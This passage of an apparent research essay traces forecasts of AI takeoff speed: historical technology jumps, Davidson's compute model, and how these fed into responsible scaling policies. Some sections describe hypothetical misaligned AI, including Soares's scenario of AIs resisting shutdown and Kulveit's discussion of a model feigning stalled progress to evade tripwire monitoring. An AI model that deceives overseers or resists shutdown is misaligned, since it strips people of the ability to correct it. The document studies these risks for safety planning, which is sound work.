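| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
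| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some famous inventions are not among the sudden jumps. Penicillin, for example, seems to have been little more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, though it was much less unpleasant to take. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of the AI trends it examined, chess ratings and image recognition.

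Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. But they were rare in any given year, occurring about once per thousand years of a trend.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer surprised by a jump should not expect progress to return to its old rate.

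### Jumps that people could have predicted

Two of the ten jumps came out of fairly smooth trends. The Wright brothers' first airplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early airplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. By the time an airplane could make the crossing, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement in airplane speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

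Intercontinental missiles had to produce a jump for a more exact reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range determines its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2, or √(*gR*/2). For a range of 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots, the figure Grace gives, while the fastest Atlantic crossing on record in 1945 averaged 288 knots. A slower missile would have fallen short, so anyone who saw rockets improving faster than airplanes could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a rocket could cross the Atlantic.

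This is the most useful result for anyone who wants a warning about AI. A dangerous task may need several skills, and a model that lacks one of them will fail however good it is at the rest. Testers who record only whether the model succeeds may see no progress for years before a sudden success. They may see it coming if they measure each skill separately, provided they know which skills matter.

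Other jumps on the list would have been much harder to foresee. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity at the temperatures where the new materials achieved it. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted it, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and served mainly to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* owed much to the ambition of one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, and lost money for years.

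### What the survey implies for AI

The researchers searched for jumps, so the share of trends in which they found one is weak evidence about technology in general. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, and it left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. Ten events in 37 trends also do not imply that a technology has a 27 percent chance of jumping, because a single event can affect several trends and some trends jump repeatedly. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

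The choice of measure matters beyond the case of the bomb. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days, about as long as a fast ship took to carry them, so the telegraph was a 2,085-year jump only for short messages.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier data, as it does for the ship *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest ships, because the group lacked a long record for ships in general. If the size of the navy's ships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. But their growth better fits a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early on that curve.

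The *Great Eastern* was an unusual ship despite the smaller figure. The hyperbola for cargo capacity becomes infinite in about 1869, 11 years after the launch, so the ship could not have been more than 11 years early, whatever its size. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, used length instead and got about 40 years, the time it took for anyone to build a longer ship. He found that estimates for round-the-world travel records also depended on the choice of measure. An airplane flight that broke the record in 1931 was 11 years early if one extrapolates the travel time and about 40 years early if one extrapolates its logarithm.

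The survey also ignored every jump of less than ten years. Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer covers perhaps ten months of progress, so a jump of a single year could carry a model across it without appearing in the survey. Chess programs were about four years ahead of their trend in 2008, and AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend in 2012. AI Impacts reasonably counted neither as a discontinuity, but a jump of either size would far exceed the buffer. The survey can therefore support Christiano's broad forecast, but it does not show that periodic tests would detect a dangerous ability in time.

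### Sempere's base rate

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, later tried to avoid the problem of selection by taking technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each of 50 technologies, he judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50.

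To compare this with AI Impacts' results, Sempere assumed that a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. This gave him four in 50, which he rounded up to a chance of about 10 percent that a technology will ever have such a jump. For technologies with big jumps since 1750, the jump came on average 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. He therefore put the chance at about 1 percent a year for a technology that will jump at some point, and 0.1 percent a year for one about which nothing else is known. The 0.1 percent matches AI Impacts' yearly rate, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because his assumption of one third was close to the 32 percent in the group's results.

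For AI, Sempere raised the figures to 30 percent and 2 percent a year, which together imply a chance of about 5 percent over a decade. He admitted he had no principled method for this adjustment. His sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but his judgments are rougher, because he relied mostly on Wikipedia and had no common measure of size. His categories also vary greatly in breadth. Robotics and condoms each count as one technology, though a broad field has more places for a jump to occur.

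### Reasons AI might be different

A base rate is only a starting point if AI differs from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews eleven arguments that it does. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The review appeared on February 23, 2018, a day before Christiano's essay, and discusses some of the same topics, including human evolution and self-improvement. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the post introducing the review, says that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time". This is direct evidence that the two projects knew of each other, but it suggests that they worked in parallel more than that one drew on the other. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace said other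 people had told her the list of arguments was particularly useful, but her remark doesn't connect the list to any policy.

The group found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open. One argument is that once a single AGI exists, its owner can copy it cheaply onto vast numbers of computers. The group replied that this is true of all software, and that copying can make an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

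Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would make enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts answered that people have discovered many simple things before, yet large jumps have been rare. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress. The 2020 survey found many more, which weakens this reply and several others that relied on jumps being rare.

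The later survey gave more support to the argument from uneven skills. A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, so by the time it is good enough at the hardest part, it may be far better than people at the others. A self-driving car that is safe enough to use might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. The group objected that one technology often replaces another without a large jump, and that people can usually combine their own skills with a machine that does only part of the job. But the transatlantic airplane followed this pattern, with range as its weakest point. The second objection is stronger, since a person working with an AI can often supply what the AI lacks. Tests of people working with models might therefore detect a dangerous ability before the model has all of it.

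The review also considered thresholds at which a small technical improvement makes a product far more useful. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 meters a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed early. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would not. The group cited nuclear weapons as support, since their power jumped but their cost-effectiveness apparently did not.

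Competition is a good reason to expect smooth economic effects from AI, but a weaker reason to expect dangerous abilities to develop smoothly, because it smooths progress only toward things people are trying to obtain. Most developers are not trying to build a model that helps with biological weapons, and that ability would be a by-product of general training. In the survey, product features that were not the main purpose, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for measures close to a product's purpose. The comparison is rough, because it includes jumps that were not robust and several overlapping trends in ship size and building height, but it suggests that an ability nobody is aiming for may advance less smoothly than the products developers sell.

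## Models that forecast takeoff from computing power

AI Impacts' count of past technological jumps could not show how long a takeoff without jumps would last. Researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to estimate this from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation, wrote the "biological anchors" forecast. She used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities using 2020 algorithms. Her median estimate was about 10^35 arithmetic operations. She then assumed that better algorithms would steadily lower this requirement, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets steadily raised the compute used in the largest training run. In her model, human-level AI arrives when the largest training run uses as much compute as required. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, she originally forecast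 this for about 2050 and later revised the date to about 2040. Her model left out any help that weaker AI might give to AI research before then.

Tom Davidson's January 2023 report for Open Philanthropy accounted for that help. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and companies could arrange it within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20 percent level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because roughly half of the $100 trillion produced each year pays for labor. Davidson admitted that the 20 percent starting point was fairly arbitrary. He reasoned that a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5 percent, and that AI might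 already be transforming the world at 50 percent.

### The formula and the distance to cross

Davidson measured AI progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. "Software" is the efficiency of the training algorithms. If it doubles, chips perform three times as many operations per dollar and the budget grows fivefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 30. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

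g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Davidson then estimated what he called the effective FLOP gap. This is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks to the amount needed for AI that can do 20 percent of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

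Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for this number is weak. His median requirement for full automation was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He doubted that an AI trained with 10^27 operations, about 300 times the largest run of the time, could do a fifth of cognitive work, which limits the gap between the two levels to nine orders of magnitude. He also guessed that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, so his guess implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

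Human brains suggest a much smaller gap. In people, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, so if the pattern held, it would add about 120 points. Davidson thought that would be enough to cross the whole gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But this reasoning treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI may be good at some tasks long before it is passable at others. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude as a compromise between estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

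### From eight years to three

Davidson first calculated how fast people would cross the gap if AI gave them no help. He expected investment to accelerate once companies and governments "woke up" to AI's value. In his main scenario this happened around 2034, a date that Alexander already found much too late when he wrote about the report in 2023. After that point, Davidson expected these growth rates, with spending on the largest run split into total spending and the run's share of it:

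| Component | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software | 31% | 2.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 23%, rising later | 3 years |
| World spending on AI computing | 23% | 3 years |
| Share of it used in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a cap | 1 year |

The rates for software and chips come from semi-endogenous growth models, in which economists assume that further advances require more and more research. Davidson fitted these models to past data and found that software efficiency had doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative software research. So if cumulative research grows by 25 percent a year, efficiency grows by about 31 percent.

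The four rates add up to 149 percent a year. Dividing by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, gives about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Once the largest run's share of the world's chips can't grow any further, the rate falls to about 0.33. Davidson's rounded figures are 0.7 and 0.4, presumably because he expected chips to improve faster as research spending rose. He assumed the largest run's growing share of chips would cover one of the four orders of magnitude. At 0.4 a year, the remaining three would take about eight years.

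The full model treats investment more carefully and includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out. Without help from AI, it gives a longer takeoff of about 12 years. AI's help shortens this considerably. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, so if AI at least matches the work they used to do, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). If AI does far more work than people did, output rises further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the increase.

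Economists represent such bottlenecks with a parameter, ρ, in a formula that combines the output *y* of every task into a total:

*Y* = (∑ *y*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a task with unlimited output drops out of the sum, so it cannot make up for shortages elsewhere. Only the share 1 − *a* of tasks that people still do remains, and each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as much effort. Total output is then (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ − 1) times its original level. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which gives a maximum gain of 1/(1 − *a*)³. Automating half of all research tasks would therefore multiply research output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters would multiply it by between 4 and 64.

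A much simpler calculation in the report roughly shows the total effect. Let *x* be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose that without AI's help it would fall by 1 per unit of time. Going from 80 percent to zero would then take 0.8 units. If AI's help multiplies the speed by 1/*x*, the same fall takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's simulations showed nearly the same ratio, which accounts for the fall from 12 years to about five.

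Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which consisted of 10,000 simulations with different inputs. He discarded combinations of inputs implying that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. For example, if full automation required only 10^30 operations, a gap of six orders of magnitude would mean that developers had already trained AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive work. Discarding such cases lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years.

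The simulations also accounted for the fact that AI research could be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In that case, AI is already speeding up research considerably when it reaches the 20 percent level, where the measurement of takeoff begins. This lowered the median to about three years.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---:|
| Simple model, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
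| Full model with AI doing research | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo median, smaller gap | 4 years |
| Monte Carlo median, research easier to automate | 3 years |

One in ten simulations gave a takeoff of less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gave more than 12.5 years, though another passage of the report gives the upper figure as 11. These results assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson adjusted them by eye for factors the model leaves out, such as delays in putting AI to use. His personal median stayed at three years, but his 10th and 90th percentiles widened to 0.3 and 20 years.

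Even the middle of this range is at the edge of what Christiano called slow takeoff. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output in the simulations was 8.4 years. It fell to 2.4 years at two years before and 0.7 years at one year before. On a smooth curve through these figures, output rises by roughly 80 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires. The numbers are too rough to settle such a close result, and Davidson thought the growth rates were too high because the model has no delays in deployment. But a forecast with no jumps can clearly produce something close to a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

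Davidson expected progress to be even faster after full automation, with superintelligence arriving less than a year after AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 20,000 researchers two years, or 40,000 years of work. By the time AI can do the research itself, further progress might be 100 times harder, so the next doubling would take 4 million years of work. But training the AI would require so many chips that a tenth of them could run about 100 million copies of it. These copies could do the work in about two weeks, though Davidson's own estimate was about a month.

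The next doubling could come even sooner. If the number of AI researchers grows in line with software efficiency, each doubling of past research multiplies their number by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The following doubling takes twice as much work, so the larger workforce finishes it in about 16 percent less time. Davidson estimated a roughly 65 percent chance of such a "software-only singularity", at least a temporary one. Experiments that need scarce chips, or training runs that take months, could slow or prevent it.

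### What the model assumes about continuity

Davidson built continuity into the model, so these results are not evidence that AI progress will be continuous. In his main scenario, AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks at 10^32 operations and 100 percent at 10^36, and he drew a smooth path between the two points. No simulation can produce a training run that costs slightly more than the last and suddenly lets AI automate half of the economy. The model comes closest to a jump when the gap between the two points is very small, because growing budgets could then cross it within months.

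Davidson listed continuous improvement among the model's assumptions. He gave about a 6 percent chance to a jump around the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly because of this possibility, he added about ten percentage points to his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He based these figures on his own judgment of the arguments, not on the simulations.

Alexander noted that the report mostly assumed away the worry of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, that somebody might invent a new kind of AI that makes calculations about compute irrelevant. The simulations give people who share that worry no reason to change their minds. But they suggest that even if progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, it may leave little time. Davidson described the result as a possible reply to Christiano, who he thought was probably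 right that progress would be continuous but may have underestimated its speed.

The size of the gap affects how many rounds of tests a policy would require within it. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A gap of four orders of magnitude contains between six and seven such increases, while a gap of one order of magnitude contains fewer than two. But a developer could not use Davidson's model to decide where to put a capability threshold. Davidson wrote that it can forecast when AI could automate 30 percent of research, for example, but not when AI will become superhuman at deception or understand its own situation.

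The useful period of warning may also be shorter than the takeoff. When he laid out the strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson argued that AI capable of giving a clear warning would probably come after the 20 percent level, and AI capable of killing everyone would probably come before the 100 percent level. People might also not notice the warning until some time after AI became capable of giving it.

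### Where "effective compute" came from

Hernandez and Brown used Davidson's unit of measurement, effective compute, before he did. In a May 2020 paper on algorithmic efficiency, they estimated how much of it was available to the largest AI experiments. Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same period, image recognition algorithms became 25 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold.

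They defined effective compute by comparison with older methods. It is the amount of computation it would have taken to match the models of 2018 by enlarging those of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no cleverer ideas. OpenAI likened this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Davidson's formula expresses the same idea, and its only addition is to split training compute into FLOP per dollar and dollars spent.

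Anthropic could have learned about the unit from its own staff rather than from Davidson's report. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) lists both men's affiliation as Anthropic, so they were at the company by May 2022, eight months before Davidson's report and sixteen before the first RSP. Their co-authors included Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Nicholas Joseph, all of whom Hernandez and Brown had thanked for conversations or comments on the 2020 paper. The shared unit is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic borrowed from Davidson. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic's own staff brought the idea with them, although their presence at the company does not show who put the unit into the policy.

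The research on efficiency did have some connection to the debate about takeoff, however. Hernandez and Brown also thanked Christiano and Katja Grace, and drew on a 2013 study in which Grace had found that algorithms in several fields improved fairly smoothly over periods of years. Hernandez had helped develop forecasting methods at Open Philanthropy before he joined OpenAI, according to Arden Koehler, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. So forecasters may have influenced Anthropic's choice of unit through this earlier work. But Hernandez and Brown gave a broader reason for their research. They thought measurements would help policymakers and companies judge how much progress to expect from AI, a question on which people disagreed greatly.

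Davidson's report has a more direct connection to the people who designed RSPs. He wrote it as part of his job at Open Philanthropy. He thanked Holden Karnofsky and Christiano for feedback, so both were familiar with at least some of his work by January 2023, around the time METR was first formulating the idea of an RSP. He also thanked Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for feedback, and Carl Shulman for many of the core ideas. Since Yudkowsky and Soares are on the list, being thanked clearly did not imply endorsing the conclusions. The acknowledgments show that Karnofsky and Christiano knew of a detailed argument that gradual progress could be very fast, but not that either designed a policy in response to it.

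### Later estimates

Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that the efficiency of the relevant algorithms had been doubling every 2.5 years, which looks too cautious in light of later research. In 2022, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* had already estimated a doubling time of about nine months for image recognition. It argued that Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months was too slow because they had chosen an easy level of performance to match. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

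A doubling every 8.4 months is about 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, while software contributes about 0.13 in Davidson's simple model. Substituting the faster rate and changing nothing else shortens the last three orders of magnitude from almost eight years to a little over four, not counting any help from AI.

Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This figure describes how quickly developers reproduce what others have achieved, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. It therefore cannot simply replace Davidson's figure for progress at the frontier.

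Hernandez and Brown had warned of an error in the opposite direction. Researchers can measure efficiency gains only after somebody has reached a given level of ability, but much of the progress may be in reaching that level in the first place. Hernandez and Brown guessed that an older game-playing method might have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to play Go as well. Nobody has been able to measure this part of the progress for dangerous abilities that no model has yet shown.

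Effective compute is usually training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. This calculation works best if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. But MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. For example, an algorithm might save half the compute in a small run and nine tenths in a large one. Some of the apparent improvement in software is then a result of larger training runs, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might achieve less than Davidson's model implies. Any company that uses effective compute to schedule its tests has the same problem, because the result depends on the scale at which it measures efficiency.

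Forecasters have also revised their estimates of how much AI will help before it can do all of the work. In 2023, Kokotajlo ran Davidson's model with his own inputs, lowering the compute needed for full automation to about 3 × 10^29 operations and the gap to two orders of magnitude, and got an explosion of progress in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads, later published a scenario called *AI 2027* and an accompanying model. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

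That change concerns the same feedback that cut Davidson's estimate from 12 years to five. If AI helps less before full automation, the early part of takeoff is slower and leaves more time for tests. The last part may not be slower, since full automation could still bring a large acceleration.

Agreement among these models would be stronger evidence if separate groups had built them. Programmers at Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's simulations, and Epoch AI's team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists Davidson and Cotra, with Kokotajlo as a research adviser.

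## From forecasts to proposals for conditional limits, 2021 to mid-2023

In 2021 most writing about takeoff still concerned dates and speeds. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarized hundreds of pages of technical reports that dealt almost entirely with the year in which AI would bring about a qualitatively different future. By mid-2023 Karnofsky and several AI companies were writing about the conditions under which a developer should stop. Whether such conditions make sense depends partly on whether people can learn anything about dangerous AI by studying AI that is not yet dangerous.

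### What weak systems can teach

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in June 2022 that disagreements about AI safety often come from an intuition about continuity that people seldom examine. *Continuity Assumptions* contrasts a step, where a value changes all at once, with a curve that looks like a step from a distance but still has points on the way up. If AI progress follows such a curve, researchers will be able to study systems that reason generally but within limits, and systems that try to deceive people but are bad at it. If progress has a true step, the systems before it are too weak to teach researchers much, and the systems after it are too dangerous to experiment on.

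Kulveit described how a developer could use the systems in between. While training a large model, the developer would keep testing it on "tripwires", tasks that reveal an ability to deceive. If that ability grows continuously, the model will not go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in a single training step. The people overseeing it could see the ability growing faster and slow or pause training. This reasoning is close to that of an RSP and came fifteen months before the first one. Kulveit explicitly based it on continuity and referred readers to Christiano's 2018 writing. But like Alexander, who linked gradual progress to testing the same year, Kulveit did not design the policies.

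One commenter imagined a new algorithm that trains an AI from nothing to the level of a preschool child in one day, and to superintelligence the next. Progress would be continuous by Kulveit's definition, yet nobody would have time to learn from the intermediate stages. Kulveit replied that training past human level would be the developer's choice, and that sensible monitoring would stop it. Another commenter asked how the developer would know the AI had passed human level, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about that point. A third commenter seems right that the distinction between steep and discontinuous progress loses its practical importance once the change happens faster than people can react.

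Kulveit also distinguished continuity over time from continuity over learning effort. An ability may jump between model releases but rise much more gradually when plotted against the amount of training. A developer can take advantage of this by scheduling tests by compute instead of by date, as Anthropic later did.

The same month, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* forecast a change that would defeat this kind of learning. He expected some team's AI to begin performing well far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the world. Its good behavior would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn" and compared it to human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that ate and mated, but when their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal and instead invented condoms.

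Soares illustrated the danger with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games to pursue goals described in English, to accept being shut down and to avoid stripping the landscape of resources. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AIs' abilities spread to new domains and they begin to resist shutdown. Soares argued that training pulls AIs toward general competence because many different tasks reward the same accurate reasoning, but that nothing comparable pulls their goals toward what the operators want.

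Soares had often heard the reply that a larger organization, perhaps a government, would have a slightly worse AI first. He answered that natural selection had produced humans, who suddenly surpassed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He listed several possible responses to this and declined to argue further. His forecast of a sharp turn therefore relies heavily on the argument from evolution, which Christiano had disputed in the 2018 essay and the 2021 debate.

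The sharp left turn would undermine tests of a model's intentions more than tests of its abilities, because a developer testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon does not have to trust the model's good behavior in earlier tests. But if dangerous abilities also appear between one test and the next, both kinds of test fail. Soares expected models to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. He admitted it was awkward that skeptics of his view would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late.

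Christiano took a position between these two. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025), he agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. A policy of conditional limits depends on something like this view, because a developer that could learn nothing from earlier failures would not know what to fix after stopping for a worrying test.

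### Karnofsky's scenarios and standards

In August 2022 Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", a method of answering strategic questions by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one. In his scenario, a fictional company called Magma expects to build such an AI within about a year. Magma can delay by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor overtaking it.

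Karnofsky noted that this scenario implies a fast takeoff, because a nearly ordinary world is about to change completely, and that reality would probably differ in this respect. He chose it partly because a few momentous decisions are easier to think through than the twentieth decision in a year about releasing a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous model. Karnofsky, whom ARC Evals thanked for help with RSPs, had therefore worked out much of his strategy in a scenario that left out the gradual period. This is evidence against the idea that the policies simply grew out of gradualism.

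In June 2023 Karnofsky listed four kinds of work that could reduce the risk from misaligned AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. Under standards, he sketched a rule for an AI that seems able to replicate autonomously, meaning roughly that it could make thousands of copies of itself, with tens of millions of dollars available to them, and withstand attempts by a few private companies to shut it down. The developer could not deploy such an AI, or scale up much further, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Outsiders would test the security by trying to break in, and the company would publish its reasons for believing the AI was aligned. This rule was an if-then commitment, though Karnofsky did not call it one, and it came three months before ARC Evals described RSPs.

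Karnofsky defended the rule mainly on political grounds. He argued that even a vague, voluntary standard would make it more embarrassing to scale up recklessly. Once several leading companies joined, the others would find it harder to attract staff and customers, and pledges might spread as they had in farm animal welfare. Governments could later hire the people who ran the system and copy its rules. These arguments don't require smooth progress, but the trigger requires some, because it works only if the test finds that a model can replicate before the model can do something worse that the test doesn't cover.

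Karnofsky expected AI takeoff to be explosive by historical standards, and wrote that Davidson's analysis implied there might be only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. But he thought even months could be enough for human-level AIs to do a lot of work on safety.

Karnofsky claimed no credit for new ideas and said he was relying heavily on conversations, especially with Christiano and with Carl Shulman, who had given Davidson many of his core ideas. This is the clearest documented link before September 2023 between the forecasters and a proposal for conditional limits, but it does not show which ideas came from whom, or that anyone inferred the rule from a forecast. Karnofsky also disclosed that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he had personal as well as professional ties to the company that published the first RSP.

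Karnofsky quoted a comment in which Shulman used a growth rate from the forecasts to warn that limits on AI might not hold for long. Shulman took effective compute to be growing at least fourfold a year, which is at least sixteenfold over two years. At that rate, a developer that ignored the rules and had a sixteenth of the others' resources could produce the same danger in one to two years. Restrictions on nuclear power or genetically modified crops had lasting effects even though some countries did not adopt them, whereas restrictions on AI would bring only a limited delay. Shulman thought the delay could still be valuable if people used it to solve alignment.

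### OpenAI's preference for a gradual transition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He said OpenAI would release successively more powerful systems so that people could experience their benefits and harms, and governments could introduce regulation, while the stakes were fairly low. Altman also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw it from use. He added that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit growth in the compute they used.

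So a leading company had put gradualism and conditional limits in the same document seven months before the first RSP. But Altman did not derive one from the other, and he was expressing a preference about takeoff more than a forecast. He wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast, and he added in a footnote (included in the copy posted as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*) that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. A policy based on testing depends on abilities actually rising gradually, whereas Altman's plan depended on OpenAI being able to make the transition more gradual.

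Altman thanked Christiano, Karnofsky and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for reviewing drafts. Christiano and Karnofsky had therefore read a proposal for public stopping standards by February 2023, around the time METR says it was formulating the idea of an RSP. It is unclear from the acknowledgments whether they had suggested those standards. Altman also thanked Soares, who later published his comments. Soares did not expect releasing weak systems to smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw, and he thought Altman had adjusted some wording without engaging with the main disagreements.

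*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (June 2023) was an attempt by two outsiders to state the best version of OpenAI's case. They added the step that Altman had left out, reasoning that if takeoff is slow and continuous, an evaluation can reveal dangerous capabilities before developers release any truly dangerous system. The leading companies could then agree to slow down and use the time to improve alignment or arrange a longer delay. The two had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and said they had filled many gaps themselves. A commenter objected that nobody can just choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

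### The overhang argument

Altman's case for building AGI soon relied on the idea of a compute overhang, also called a hardware overhang. An overhang could build up if governments banned larger training runs for a fixed period while manufacturers kept improving their chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, the same budget would buy 4 times as much after five years, 16 times as much after ten and 256 times as much after twenty. When the ban ended, developers could use the accumulated improvement at once. A pause meant to reduce the danger might then cause AI to advance in months as much as it otherwise would have in years.

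The argument was already common in 2022, when Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, listed a version of it among objections to slowing down. It gives people who believe that gradual progress is safer a reason to prefer conditional limits, which take effect when a test reveals a danger, to an immediate moratorium. But the argument also applies, at least in part, to conditional limits, because chips also accumulate while developers wait for their protections to improve, and the end of such a pause could be just as abrupt.

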